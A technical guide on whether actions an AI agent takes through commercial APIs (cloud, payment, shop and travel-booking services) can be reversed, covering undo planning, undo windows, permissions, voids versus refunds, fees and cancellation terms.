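2. For each of these pre-states, work out every post-state the operation might produce.
3. For each pair, ask the planner for a plan that starts at the post-state and ends at the pre-state.
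4. If every pair has a plan, report the operation as undoable. Otherwise report the pairs that have none.

The pseudocode in the slides runs the plan from pre-state to post-state, which is backwards. There may be infinitely many possible pre-states, so the checker builds a smaller set from the facts that matter to the operation and its undo plans. If every operation in the API passes, any sequence of calls can be undone, but a single operation that fails the check removes that guarantee.

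Most operations would fail this check on a machine's creation time alone, so the administrator first chooses a projection, which is the set of properties to compare. An administrator undoing a change to the number of web servers can safely ignore creation times, but needs to include a machine's address if other systems use it to refer to the machine.

The patent uses "projection" more broadly, to include changes to the operations themselves. One such change removes unrecoverable failures from the model. For example, a new resource sometimes stays in the "initializing" state indefinitely and doesn't respond to API calls. No plan leads out of that state, so the operation would fail the check if the model included this outcome. Another change replaces a real delete with a pseudo-delete. Wada and Weber recommend restricting the model as little as possible.

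An administrator can run the check offline or online. The offline check covers every operation in every situation, which is more than most people need because some of those situations may never arise. The online check tests one operation against the current state just before the call. This gives exactly the answer the administrator needs, but it is slow because the program has to query Amazon for the current state each time.

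Weber and colleagues ran the offline check on all 35 operations. It generated 1,330 planning problems and took 11.0 seconds, and the result stays valid until someone changes the projection. They also found that routine jobs, such as enlarging a disk or adding a second database server, can be undone under a suitable projection. Carrying out a ten-step plan takes about 145 seconds, longer than finding one, and the practical cases needed no more than 20 steps.

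Those 11 seconds don't include the time people spent writing the model. The projection in that test also left out unrecoverable errors and a few properties, and added the pseudo-delete and undelete operations. The check therefore covered a version of Amazon's API in which operations never hang forever and deleted disks still exist. For each resource, such as a machine, the model records that it exists and how it connects to other things, but not its internal state, which was left for future work.

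Daum and colleagues, including Weber, later found a flaw in the method. The paper describes a positive result as a formal guarantee, but the smaller set of pre-states can omit a state in which the operation is not undoable, so the checker could wrongly report the operation as undoable. This didn't happen on Amazon's API, where the checker instead reported undoable operations as not undoable because the model left out some rules that Amazon enforces. For example, without the rule that a stopped machine has no address attached, the checker considered stopped machines with an address, found no way back to that impossible state, and reported the start operation as not undoable.

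Daum and colleagues' own method covers all the relevant states and derives such rules automatically. It classified every operation correctly in 15 to 16 seconds. The only operation that truly could not be undone was creating an autoscaling group. They call it "rectifiable", meaning that a plan can restore every fact that was true before, though extra facts may remain. They treat the extra facts as harmless, which is reasonable in a planning puzzle, but extra entries on a bank statement may matter to somebody.

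### What the presence of a reversal endpoint shows

The reviewer has less information than the checker had. An OpenAPI file doesn't record which facts `POST /refunds` changes, apart from whatever the provider wrote in the description, and it contains none of the values that existed before the agent acted. Under the definition, finding the endpoint adds one operation to those a plan can use, but it doesn't show whether any plan built from those operations restores the pre-state.

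A matching endpoint therefore proves only that the API has a call that may help reverse the action. The reversal may also need other steps, as with the flight, or a value that nobody saved, as with the PATCH. The call may restore most properties but lose one that somebody depended on, like the machine's address. The service may also refuse the call because a time limit has passed or the caller lacks permission.

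The reviewer can fill in the missing effects from the documentation or by experiment, and then has to choose a projection. The table assumes that each call in the shop API does what its description suggests. The second column gives an undemanding projection, and the last column lists a property that no documented call would restore.

| Forward operation | What the reversal must restore | Possible plan | What the plan does not restore |
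|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /payments` | the total the customer has paid | refund the full amount | a statement without the two entries |
| `POST /refunds` | the total the customer has paid | charge the same amount again | a statement without the two entries |
| `POST /orders` | no open order for the goods | cancel the order | an order history without the order |
| `POST /orders/{id}/cancel` | an open order for the goods | place the same order again | the original order number |
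| `POST /customers` | no record for the customer | delete the record | the next unused customer number |
| `PATCH /customers/{id}` | the field the agent changed | send the old value | the time of the last change |
| `DELETE /customers/{id}` | the customer's details | create a record from a saved copy | the customer's old `id` |
| `POST /messages` | a customer who has not received the message | none | |

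A payment can be undone if the reviewer cares only about the total, but not if the reviewer also cares about the statement. The endpoint list doesn't show which properties matter, so someone has to name them before a reversal endpoint can be used to judge whether the call is reversible.

### What the absence of a reversal endpoint shows

In the table, cancelling an order, refunding a payment and deleting a customer had no candidate for reversal when the reviewer matched endpoints one to one. Each now has a possible reversal plan made from ordinary calls, which a search for reversal endpoints would miss. The reviewer would have to accept a new order number, more entries on the statement or a new customer `id`, respectively.

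It is hard to say how often a longer plan can reverse an action when no single action can. Daum and colleagues tested 35 sets of standard planning puzzles for rectifiability, meaning whether an action's effects can be taken back well enough. In nine sets, every action could be rectified by a single action. In four others, the planner found longer plans for some actions, and in 17 it proved that many actions could not be rectified by any plan. Puzzles are a poor guide to commercial APIs, but these results suggest that longer plans work less often than single actions.

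The remedy may also lie outside the documented API. A provider's website might offer a "restore" button that uses an unpublished endpoint, or its support staff might be able to recover a record by hand. This varies by service. Daum and colleagues note that Amazon's web pages and other cloud management tools offer the same operations as the API, so they give an administrator no additional remedy. Even so, according to the patent, a resource stuck in "initializing" needs human intervention, so people could sometimes fix problems that API calls could not.

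Whether an action can be reversed depends on who would reverse it. If the shop's provider restores deleted customer records only on request, an agent that can only call endpoints can't undo a deletion, but the shop can get the record back by phoning the provider and perhaps waiting a day. The reviewer's notes should say both that the agent can't reverse the deletion and that the shop can.

When the list of endpoints is complete and the effects of every call are known, a correct planner that finds no sequence of calls reversing the action proves that the API has none. Sometimes a test that needs much less computation is enough. Wada and Weber point out that if no plan exists even when the preconditions are dropped and every call is always allowed, none can exist with the preconditions in force. About half of Daum and colleagues' proofs that an action was not rectifiable came from a similarly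 rough test, which took a tenth of a second on average.

A reviewer can apply a rough version of this test to an endpoint list by checking whether any call could change the relevant fact. `POST /customers` can write a deleted customer's details again, but once a message is sent, no other endpoint in the shop's list takes a message as input or acts on one. This is much stronger evidence that sending can't be reversed than the lack of an endpoint with "unsend" in its name. It still covers only the documented API, so it can't rule out an unsend button on the provider's website.

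The message also shows a limit of the planning approach. Wada and Weber intend their method for systems whose state is essentially in computer memory or on disk, but what a customer learns by reading a message isn't stored in either place.

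## When a reversal call will be accepted

A provider's server checks each refund or other reversal request when it arrives, and it can refuse even a documented one because the goods have shipped, a deadline has passed or the agent's credentials don't cover the call. An OpenAPI file rarely states these rules in a form that a program can check. Most of them are in the provider's written documentation, and some depend on settings in the customer's account.

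### The object's state and the undo window

Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, documents its cancel operation in some detail. Its API uses GraphQL, a format in which the request itself names the operation, so the reviewer would look for `orderCancel` in a list of operations instead of a path ending in `/cancel`. According to Shopify's *orderCancel*, the call works only if the order meets four conditions:

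- Nobody has cancelled it already.
- It has no pending payment authorizations.
- It has no returns in progress.
- It has no outstanding fulfillments (goods on their way to the customer, for example) that can't be cancelled.

An agent that notices a wrong order within a minute can probably cancel it, but the same call may fail once the parcel has shipped. In the second condition, "pending" presumably refers to an authorization that is still being processed, because the same page says that cancelling releases any hold on the customer's card. A program that took the condition literally might wrongly report that an order can't be cancelled while there is a hold on the card.

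Payment services have similar rules. PayPal lets a merchant void an authorized payment until the merchant has captured (collected) the full amount. After that, the merchant can only refund it.

Other reversals are accepted only before a deadline. The Key Management Service of AWS (Amazon Web Services) stores encryption keys, and deleting a key usually makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable. The service therefore requires callers to schedule a deletion 7 to 30 days ahead (30 by default) and lets them cancel it until the waiting period ends. The actual wait may be up to 24 hours longer than scheduled, and the `DescribeKey` call returns the exact deletion time.

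AWS treats stored passwords and other secrets similarly. Its Secrets Manager keeps a deleted secret for a recovery window of at least seven days, during which a `RestoreSecret` call brings it back. The secret may still exist after the window ends, because AWS does not guarantee when it will erase it, but an agent shouldn't count on getting it back. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* says that deleted repositories are kept for 90 days and that only "some" of them can be restored.

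The customer may also set the window. Fortanix, which sells key-management software, lets an administrator choose a period of 7 to 180 days during which people can undo sensitive changes to keys. If the administrator later lengthens the period, changes already made keep their old deadline. Customers who have not turned this policy on have no such window. For a service like this, the reviewer has to check the account settings as well as the endpoint list.

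### Authority and identifiers

An agent usually proves who it is with a token, a secret string that it sends with each request. The token has scopes, which limit what its holder may do. *Scopes for OAuth apps*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, lists one scope for publishing software packages and a separate one for deleting them. If an agent with only `write:packages` publishes the wrong package, GitHub will refuse its call to delete it. Whoever issued the token probably withheld the delete scope to limit the damage the agent could do, and this does prevent wrongful deletions, but it also prevents the agent from removing a package it published by mistake.

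The reviewer can check for this mismatch in advance. GitHub's replies include one header that lists the token's scopes and another that lists the scopes the operation checks for. But the right scope may not be enough. Deleting a repository requires both the `delete_repo` scope and administrator access, and GitHub still returns "403 Forbidden" if the organization has barred its members from deleting repositories. Users can also edit a token's scopes after granting them, so a check made at installation can go out of date.

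AWS instead requires one permission to schedule a key's deletion and another to call *cancel_key_deletion*. Cancelling leaves the key disabled, so someone must also call `EnableKey` before anyone can use it again. An agent could have permission to schedule the deletion but not to cancel it or re-enable the key. At Fortanix, cancelling a change also needs other people's approval if the customer has set up a quorum policy. An agent working at night might have to wait for them while the undo window runs down.

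Even with full authority, the agent must know which object to reverse. A PayPal refund call must include the ID of the captured payment in its address. *Automated refunds via PayPal REST API*, a post on PayPal's community forum, describes a developer who wants to let users refund themselves. The developer has worked out that the call needs this ID and that the user accounts on the developer's platform don't hold it. The developer may well have permission to make the call, but someone has to find the ID first.

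By default, PayPal returns a short response containing the ID, the status and some links, so the agent can easily save the ID when the reply arrives. If the reply never arrives, the customer may have paid while the agent has no record of it. PayPal recommends repeating the call with the same `PayPal-Request-Id`, a label sent with the original request. PayPal can then recognise the repeat and report on the first transaction instead of starting another. According to its software library, PayPal keeps these labels for 45 days.

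This works only if the agent's tool saved the label before sending the request. The wrapper `charge_customer` sends no label, so repeating the call after a lost reply might charge the card twice. The reviewer could ask for a small change so that the wrapper creates a label, logs it, and then sends the request with the label.

### Dependent objects and delayed failures

Other objects may now depend on the one the agent wants to remove. For example, AWS lets customers copy an encryption key, called the primary key, to data centres in other regions, where the copies are called replicas. Suppose an agent creates a primary key by mistake, a colleague replicates it, and the agent then tries to undo this by scheduling the key's deletion. According to AWS's *schedule_key_deletion*, the call succeeds and the key stops working, but AWS won't delete it while it has replicas, so it can remain in this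 state indefinitely. The primary key's waiting period begins only when AWS has deleted the last replica. Each replica has a waiting period too, so deletion takes at least 14 days even with the shortest settings.

Shopify's rule about returns is stricter, since a return in progress blocks the cancellation. That can be a useful protection. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that takes instructions in plain language, describes what can happen without one. If one operation installs a software package and a later one installs a second package that needs it, undoing only the first leaves the computer in an inconsistent state. When an administrator cancels a change to a key in Fortanix, the system also cancels every reversible change made to that key since. An agent that used this to correct its own mistake could also undo changes a colleague made later.

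A service may also accept a reversal and then fail to carry it out. Shopify runs each cancellation as a background job. In its sample reply, the list of errors is empty and the job's `done` field is `false`, which means Shopify has accepted the request but not finished the work. The caller has to check later using the record described in Shopify's *Order Cancel Job Result* (2026), which holds the current status and any errors that occurred during the cancellation. PayPal's general guide to status codes likewise includes "202 Accepted", for a request that the server will execute later.

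A wrapper written in the style of `charge_customer` would return only Shopify's first reply. The agent would see no errors and might tell the customer that it had cancelled the order. A late failure can also leave no time to retry, as when the agent requests a reversal ten minutes before a deadline and learns fifteen minutes later that it failed.

### Arguments that change the answer

For some operations, whether the caller can reverse the action depends on the arguments in the original request. In AWS Secrets Manager, the `RecoveryWindowInDays` argument to `DeleteSecret` sets how long the secret stays recoverable. If the caller sets `ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery` to true, AWS deletes the secret permanently, with no recovery window. The endpoint list includes `RestoreSecret` in both cases, so a program that pairs `DeleteSecret` with `RestoreSecret` by name would wrongly mark every deletion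 as recoverable.

An argument can also affect whether the reversal succeeds. `orderCancel` has a required `restock` argument, which controls whether Shopify returns the goods to stock. If the merchant has since deactivated the location that held the goods, cancelling a paid order with `restock` set to true fails. Cancelling an unpaid order with the same setting succeeds, but Shopify restocks nothing and the goods become unavailable. An agent that receives the error could try again with `restock` set to false, and should then tell someone that the stock count needs correcting.

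Rinci (2016), a set of conventions for functions in the Perl programming language, forbids any function that claims to support undo from mixing undoable and permanent actions. Its example is a function named `safe_delete` that moves a file to the trash, but destroys it if the caller adds `permanent=>1`. A caller who doesn't already know the function can't tell whether a given call can be undone. Rinci recommends separate functions named `trash` and `delete`.

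When a provider's endpoint accepts both reversible and irreversible requests, a reviewer can wrap it in a tool that sends only one kind. For example, a tool named `delete_secret` might take only the secret's name and always send a 30-day recovery window, so the agent can't request immediate deletion. The reviewer can then classify the tool by the one kind of request it sends. AWS has a similar control on the server for encryption keys, which lets an administrator restrict the waiting periods callers may choose. The server's control is safer than a wrapper if the agent can also reach the API another way, such as through a general tool for sending web requests.

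### Reversals that are themselves irreversible

Shopify warns in its documentation that cancelling an order is irreversible, though the merchant can still edit a few fields afterwards, such as notes and tags. Shopify lists staff errors among the reasons for using `orderCancel`, so the call can be used to correct a mistake but can't itself be undone.

Suppose an agent places order 17 by mistake and then cancels order 16. Both orders are now wrong, and the agent can correct only one of them. Its permissions could let it cancel only orders it placed within the past hour and require approval for the rest. The wrapper can enforce this with a log of the order IDs it has received.

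Other reversals can themselves be reversed. Someone who cancels the deletion of an AWS key can schedule it again, but the waiting period starts over. In Rinci, a successful undo returns the data needed to reverse that undo. Because APIs differ on this, the reviewer should check the description of each reversal endpoint for warnings like Shopify's.

### Evidence in the provider's replies

A reply from the service can describe one particular payment, whereas the endpoint list applies to payments in general. PayPal's guide includes part of a sample reply to a payment request, with three links. One retrieves the payment, one leads to the larger transaction it belongs to, and the third has the label `refund`, the method POST and a complete address with the payment's ID filled in. With this third link, the agent doesn't have to match a payment endpoint to a refund endpoint or work out which field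 holds the right identifier.

In this style of API, called HATEOAS ("hypermedia as the engine of application state"), each reply lists the requests the client can make next. In a strict version, the server would include a refund link only while it would accept a refund, so a missing link would mean that a refund would be refused. PayPal calls its links "contextual" but doesn't promise in its guide that the refund link disappears when a refund is no longer possible. The reviewer could check this in PayPal's test environment by refunding a payment in full, then fetching it again to see whether the link is still there.

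Until then, a refund link is good evidence of which call to make but weaker evidence that PayPal will accept it. A link saved on the day of the charge can't reflect a refund that a colleague made the following week, so the agent should fetch the payment again before relying on the link. Even with a fresh link, the server could refuse the call, for instance because the token lacks the right scope.

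When an agent schedules a key deletion, AWS returns a `DeletionDate`, so the agent can read the deadline for that key without looking up the waiting period in the documentation. The field is absent for a primary key with replicas because the date isn't yet known. AWS also publishes a table of how each key state affects each operation, including `CancelKeyDeletion`. A program could look up the key's current state and use the table to predict whether AWS will accept the call.

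### Undo contexts

These clues differ between providers, so a tool has to handle each provider separately. Gyawali and colleagues propose standardising them. They first suggest that developers write an "undo" routine on the server for each operation. Frameworks for remote calls already generate a small piece of connecting code, called a stub, for each operation, and would generate a second one for its undo. Depending on the service, some operations would allow an undo only for a limited time, others would reverse the action but keep the payment, and some would offer no undo.

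The second suggestion is that every reply include an undo context, which states the limits on undoing the call and gives the information needed to start. This helps most when one service calls others to do its work. A shop's order service may call a warehouse, which calls a courier, and the agent sees only the order service. Each service would combine the contexts it receives with its own limits and pass the result back. For deadlines, Gyawali and colleagues suggest taking the earliest. If a service *s* has its own deadline *d*(*s*) and calls services *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the deadline it returns is

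*D*(*s*) = min(*d*(*s*), *D*(*c*₁), …, *D*(*c*ₙ))

Suppose an agent places an order at 10:00 on Monday. The order service charges the customer through a payment service and sends a shipping request to the warehouse, which books a courier.

| Service | Its own deadline | Deadlines it receives | Deadline it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 14:00 Monday, when the van leaves | none | 14:00 Monday |
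| Warehouse | 11:30 Monday, when packing starts | 14:00 Monday | 11:30 Monday |
| Payment service | 22:00 Monday, the last chance to void the charge | none | 22:00 Monday |
| Order service | 10:00 Tuesday, under its 24-hour policy | 11:30 Monday, 22:00 Monday | 11:30 Monday |

The shop's documentation would list a 24-hour window for reversal, but the agent has 90 minutes. The agent could not have inferred the warehouse's shorter deadline from the shop's endpoint list, because that deadline comes from a system that the agent never contacts.

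For this to work, the services have to exchange deadlines as clock times rather than durations. If one allows 60 minutes from a call at 10:00 and another allows 60 minutes from a call at 10:10, the combined deadline is 11:00. A caller who took the smaller duration at 10:10 would calculate 11:10, which is ten minutes late. Undo requests also take time to travel. If the agent requests an undo one second before 11:30, the order service might void the charge but reach the warehouse after packing has started.

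Taking the earliest deadline also discards information. At noon the combined context would mark the order as no longer undoable, though the payment service could still void the charge. If the order service also sends a confirmation email that nobody can recall, a strict reading would make the whole order irreversible from the start. Listing the deadline for each part would be more useful, but this would reveal to the agent how the shop's suppliers work. Gyawali and colleagues offer the earliest deadline only as an example of how to combine contexts, and they present the whole scheme as a direction for future APIs, so an agent that uses today's services will mostly have to do without it.

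Rinci used a similar scheme on a smaller scale. A function that changed a setting returned the old value with its result, and the caller could pass that value back to undo the change. After a `PATCH /customers/{id}`, this kind of undo context would give the agent the old address, which it can't look up in the shop's API. Rinci's designer later abandoned the protocol as "inherently unreliable" because a function that failed halfway through had already changed something but had not yet returned the undo information. Undo contexts that arrive with the reply would have the same weakness whenever the connection breaks. The replacement protocol gets the undo information from each function before telling it to act.

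## Refunds, voids and cancelled bookings

The reviewer matched `POST /payments` to `POST /refunds` because no other call in the shop's list returns money. Most payment services also offer a call, usually named "void" or "cancel", that stops a payment before any money moves. Which call applies depends on how far the payment has got, and a void normally leaves much less behind than a refund.

### The states of a card payment

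A card payment begins with authorization, when the customer's bank approves the payment and reserves the money. The customer can't spend that money elsewhere, but the bank hasn't sent it yet. At capture, the merchant or its payment provider asks for the reserved money, and the payment settles when the provider receives it. These steps can be days apart. *Place a hold on a payment method*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, gives the example of a hotel that authorizes the full price before a guest arrives and captures it at checkout.

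Another payment company, Adyen, gives each stage its own status. This table follows the main ones in Adyen's *Payments lifecycle*:

| Adyen's status | Where the money is | Call that reverses the payment |
|---|---|---|
| `Authorised` | reserved by the customer's bank | cancel |
| `SentForSettle` | on its way, after Adyen's request to transfer it | refund |
| `Settled` | with Adyen, which may not have paid the merchant yet | refund |
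| `Expired` | with the customer, because nobody captured it in time | none needed |

According to Adyen's *Cancel* and *Refund*, a merchant can cancel a payment only before capture and refund it only afterwards. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes the same rule, under which a payment with the status `requires_capture` needs a cancel call, because Stripe won't refund it directly, and a payment that has succeeded can no longer be cancelled. An agent that can only call refund would therefore fail on a payment that has been authorized but not captured, when a mistake is cheapest to fix.

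The names vary too. PayPal's call is "void", Stripe and Adyen use "cancel", and Mollie's *Place a hold for a payment* uses both terms, as "cancel (void)". A matching program that looks only for "refund" and "void" beside a payment would miss the cancel call at Stripe and Adyen.

Adyen also has an endpoint for merchants who don't know whether a payment has been captured. According to Adyen's *Reversal*, a POST to `/payments/{paymentPspReference}/reversals` cancels an uncaptured payment and refunds a captured one. This is convenient for an agent, but the agent can't tell from the endpoint's name which of the two will happen. The immediate reply contains only the status `received`. Adyen reports the outcome later in a webhook, a message to the merchant's server. In the sample webhook, the field `modification.action` has the value `refund`. The endpoint doesn't work for payments that the merchant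 captured in several parts.

Until 2025, Stripe blurred the same distinction by creating a Refund object when an uncaptured payment was cancelled, even though no money had gone back to the customer. Stripe's *Remove refund from partial capture and payment cancellation flow* (2025) ended this, and a cancelled authorization no longer appears in the list of refunds or in refund webhooks. A program that confirms reversals by looking for a Refund object would now wrongly treat the cancellation as failed.

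### Why a void comes closer to exact reversal

A void cancels a payment before any money has moved from the customer to the merchant, so the bank only has to release the amount it reserved. A refund starts after the money has moved, so the provider has to make a second payment in the other direction, with its own timing, costs and ways of failing. Adyen's *Why did my refund fail?* notes that card networks treat captures and refunds in the same way, so the same failures can affect both.

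A void may not undo every effect of a payment. The customer's bank may keep the money reserved after Adyen has marked the payment `Cancelled`, and another purchase might fail for lack of funds until the bank releases it. Adyen suggests that the customer ask the bank to do so. Stripe warns that some card statements don't distinguish a reserved amount from a completed charge, so a customer may think the shop took the money. A voided payment can also incur a fee. The edition of Adyen's *Payments lifecycle* for its Essentials service places the processing fee at the `Received` stage, before authorization. Stripe lets merchants cancel an incomplete payment at no cost.

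Some payment methods charge the customer at authorization. Afterpay lets customers pay in instalments and takes the first one when it authorizes the purchase. If the merchant never captures the payment, Afterpay has to refund that instalment. Affirm does the same with the down payment it requires on very large orders. In these cases the merchant's API shows a cancelled authorization, while the customer's account shows a payment and a refund.

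A refund request can also produce a result that looks more like a void. When a merchant refunds a card payment soon after the charge, Stripe may process the refund as a reversal, so the original charge disappears from the customer's statement and no separate credit appears. The merchant makes the same API call in either case, but a program can find out which one occurred by retrieving the refund and checking whether `destination_details[card][type]` is `reversal`.

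The shop can void more payments if it delays capture. Both providers normally capture a card payment soon after authorization, but Stripe accepts `capture_method=manual` in the payment request, which reserves the money and leaves capture for a separate call. The reviewer could build this into `charge_customer` and have staff capture the agent's payments each afternoon. If staff rejected a payment, they would then need only a cancel call. Stripe recommends manual capture to merchants who make many refunds soon after payment, because it lowers their costs.

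A shop has to capture the payments it wants to keep before their authorizations expire. Stripe's authorizations for online card payments usually last seven days, after which the bank releases the money and the shop would have to charge the customer again. Some payment methods, such as iDEAL, don't let the shop authorize a payment first and capture it later.

### The fee on a refunded payment

Payment providers normally charge the merchant a processing fee. Stripe doesn't return this fee, or its currency conversion fee, when the merchant refunds the customer. Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments* explains that banks and card networks often keep the whole upfront cost of a refunded transaction.

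Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* lists card charges as starting at 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a $100 payment, that comes to $2.90 + $0.30 = $3.20. If the merchant then refunds the full amount, the money moves as follows:

| Step | Customer | Merchant | Stripe, banks and card network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −$100.00 | +$96.80 | +$3.20 |
| Full refund | +$100.00 | −$100.00 | $0.00 |
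| Total | $0.00 | −$3.20 | +$3.20 |

The customer has the full $100 back, and the merchant is $3.20 worse off than if the payment had never happened. If an agent makes *N* mistaken charges that total *T* dollars and then refunds them all, the merchant loses about

0.029*T* + 0.30*N*

One mistaken charge of $5,000 would cost the merchant $145.30 in fees. A faulty loop that charges a thousand customers $5 each moves the same total but costs about $445, because the fixed part of the fee applies to every charge. A limit on payment size would stop the single large charge but not the loop, so the reviewer may also want to limit the number of payments.

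Merchants with negotiated prices can lose more. Under Stripe's pricing policy of December 2025, a merchant with a custom agreement pays the agreement's fixed fee again for each successful card refund. If the rates were otherwise the same, the merchant would lose $3.50 by refunding the $100 in one go and $4.70 by refunding it in five parts. On standard pricing, Stripe charges nothing extra to issue a refund, except possibly for bank transfers.

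Stripe's fee page applies its rule to "all refunds", but its guide to refunds defines a reversal as a cancelled transaction on which Stripe withholds no fees. A merchant whose quick refund went through as a reversal may therefore lose less than $3.20. The merchant could check the amount lost against the account balance.

### Delays, failures and third parties

A customer who gets a refund mainly loses time. Stripe estimates that the refund appears as a credit after about 5 to 10 business days, depending on the bank. At Adyen, a payment can have the status `Refunded` up to 40 days before the customer receives the money. The status means that Adyen has deducted the amount from the merchant's account and that the bank intends to pass it on. An agent that reads `Refunded` and tells the customer the money has arrived could be more than a month early.

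A refund leaves both the charge and the credit on the customer's statement, unless it was processed as a reversal. If the customer's bank converts the currency, the customer could get back slightly more or less than they paid, because the exchange rate may have changed between the charge and the refund.

A refund can also fail to arrive. Stripe sends refunds only to the original payment method. If the card has expired, the bank usually credits its replacement, but a closed bank account can make the refund fail. The bank then returns the money to Stripe, sometimes taking up to 30 days, and Stripe puts it back in the merchant's balance. Adyen has a status for this, `RefundedReversed`, and advises the merchant to pay the customer by some method outside its platform. The customer is without the money until the merchant does so, and an agent that can use only the payment API can't make that payment.

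A low merchant balance can also delay or block a refund. Stripe takes refunds from the merchant's available balance, which excludes pending amounts. A shop that refunds this morning's charge may need to use money from earlier sales, because this morning's money is probably still pending. If the balance is too low, Stripe holds a card refund until the merchant adds funds, and marks it as failed if that takes too long. Refunds to other payment methods fail immediately. Adyen returns an insufficient funds error in the same situation.

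Refunds for some payment methods, such as Boleto in Brazil and Konbini in Japan, require the customer's bank details, so Stripe emails the customer to ask for them. If the customer ignores the email, the refund expires and fails. The endpoint list shows the same refund call for these payments as for cards.

A customer may receive the money twice if they dispute a mistaken bank debit with their bank while the merchant is issuing a refund. Stripe warns of this for several kinds of direct debit. An agent should check for an open dispute before it refunds such a payment.

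On a marketplace, part of the payment may already have gone to a seller. Under some of Stripe's marketplace arrangements, Stripe takes the refund from the marketplace's balance, and the marketplace must reverse its transfer to the seller to recover the money. Stripe's *Create a refund* lists an optional argument for this, `reverse_transfer`. If the agent omits it and nobody reverses the transfer separately, the customer gets the money back and the seller keeps their share at the marketplace's expense.

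The shop's endpoint list had no endpoint for reversing a mistaken refund. Merchants can sometimes cancel a card refund within a short period, but only through the Stripe Dashboard, the website where they manage their accounts. An agent with access only to the API therefore could not stop a refund that a member of staff could cancel by acting quickly.

### Cancelling a booking

Unlike a refund call, which deals directly with money, a cancel call ends a booking, and how much the customer gets back depends on the booking's terms.

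*Cancel reservations and insurance policies v3.2*, a guide from the travel company Booking.com, describes one endpoint, `/orders/cancel`, for hotel rooms, rental cars and car insurance. By default, a customer who cancels a rental car more than 48 hours before pick-up gets a full refund. Within 48 hours, Booking.com deducts the price of three rental days, and rentals of three days or less earn no refund. After the pick-up time, nobody gets anything back. If a car costs $40 a day, the refunds are:

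| When the customer cancels | Three-day rental ($120) | Five-day rental ($200) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 48 hours before pick-up | $120 | $200 |
| Within 48 hours of pick-up | $0 | $80 |
| After the pick-up time | $0 | $0 |

These are only the default terms. Each order contains a `schedule` object with the dates and fees that apply to that reservation, and Booking.com tells developers to rely on it instead. In the guide's sample, the late fee is a flat $25, which a developer could not have predicted from the three-day rule.

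For a hotel room, the deadline and the fee are in the order's `cancellation_details`. The reply to the cancel call confirms that Booking.com has cancelled the room but doesn't include the fee, so an agent should read the fee before making the call. The guide lists "Booked by mistake" as an example of a reason the caller can submit, but doesn't suggest that a mistake lowers the fee. The caller can set `request_property_approval` to ask the hotel to waive the fee, and the hotel can refuse.

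Airlines and flight sellers often provide a quote first. Duffel, a company that lets other businesses sell flights through its API, splits a cancellation into two calls. As Duffel's *Cancelling an Order* describes, the first call returns a quote with these fields:

- `refund_amount` and `refund_currency`, such as 90.80 and GBP
- `refund_to`, which shows whether the money goes to the original form of payment or becomes airline credit
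- `expires_at`, the time after which the caller needs a new quote

Duffel's *Order Cancellations* describes a cancellation that takes two calls. The first, `POST /air/order_cancellations`, returns a quote, and the booking stays in place until the caller confirms that quote with a second call, whose path ends in `/actions/confirm`. A program that pairs endpoints by name could easily mistake the first call for the reversal of an order. If it stopped after receiving a successful reply to that call, the passenger would still be booked on the flight.

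A booking can be cancellable but non-refundable. Duffel's *Orders* describes an `available_actions` field that lists "cancel" when the caller can cancel through the API. But according to comments in Duffel's client library, `refund_amount` may be 0.00 if the fare is non-refundable, or null if Duffel couldn't get a quote from the airline. Null means the amount is not yet known, so an agent must not treat it as zero or as a full refund.

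Airline credit can cause a different kind of loss, because it may not go to whoever paid. Duffel notes that the credit typically belongs to a specific passenger, who uses a code to get a discount on a later flight. If an agent books the wrong flight for an employee and the company pays, cancelling could leave the employee with £90.80 of credit and return no money to the company. A check that compares only the amounts would count this as a refund of £90.80.

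Virgin Atlantic's *Voluntary Cancellation Flow* shows how an airline calculates the amount. Its system treats a cancellation as a change to a new order with a price of zero:

difference = new price − old price + penalty fee

For a £600 ticket with a £150 penalty, the difference is 0 − 600 + 150 = −£450, so the airline owes the passenger £450.

Customers can sometimes pay in advance for better cancellation terms. Duffel offers "cancel for any reason" cover, which the customer buys with the flight. According to Duffel's *Adding cancel for any reason*, customers could not claim on this cover through the API during the product's beta phase. An agent that looked only at the endpoint list would have underestimated what the customer could recover.

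The amount can also depend on who cancels. Stripe's *Cancel an order*, which covers its service for buying carbon removal, is unusually clear about what the cancel call does not reverse. If the buyer cancels, Stripe refunds the subtotal but keeps the fees, so the buyer in the sample order gets back $5.50 of $5.67. If Frontier, the organisation that arranges the carbon removal, cancels because a supplier failed to deliver, Stripe refunds the full $5.67.

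### Getting the same booking back

The agent might also make the opposite mistake and cancel a flight that the passenger wanted. At Duffel, a customer creates an order by choosing an offer from a search, so rebooking the flight requires a new search. By then, the price may have risen, or another traveller may have taken the last seat.

If the original ticket cost £120, the cancellation returned £90.80 and the same flight now costs £160, the passenger ends up paying

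120 − 90.80 + 160 = £189.20

for a flight that used to cost £120. The mistake costs £69.20, made up of £29.20 that the airline kept and a £40 rise in the fare. The cancellation quote would have warned the agent about the £29.20 but not about the £40. Before confirming a cancellation that it might regret, the agent could search for the same flight and see what it costs now.

A cancel call does not always reverse the create call listed beside it, though a reviewer might assume it does. Cancelling a hotel room nearly reverses the booking if cancellation is free and the hotel has plenty of vacancies, but cancelling the last cheap seat on a busy flight may lose both the money and the seat.

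### What "refund" supports, and which fields settle the rest

From `POST /refunds`, the reviewer can infer that the merchant has a way to send some or all of a captured payment back to the customer. The endpoint's name is no evidence that the provider will return its fee, that the money will arrive quickly, or that the merchant has enough in its balance to pay. "Cancel" on a booking supports even less, since the supplier may release the booking and keep the whole price. The provider's documentation identifies fields that answer many of the remaining questions:

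| Question | Field to read |
|---|---|
| Can the merchant still void the payment? | Stripe: the payment's `status`; Adyen: `Authorised` or a later status |
| When does the authorization expire? | Stripe: `capture_before` |
| Did the provider void the payment or refund it? | Adyen: `modification.action` |
| Will the original charge disappear from the statement? | Stripe: `destination_details[card][type]` |
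| Did the refund fail, and why? | Stripe: the refund's `status` and `failure_reason` |
| How much will a cancelled booking return? | Duffel: `refund_amount`; Booking.com: `cancellation_details.fee` or `schedule` |
| Will the refund be money or credit? | Duffel: `refund_to` |

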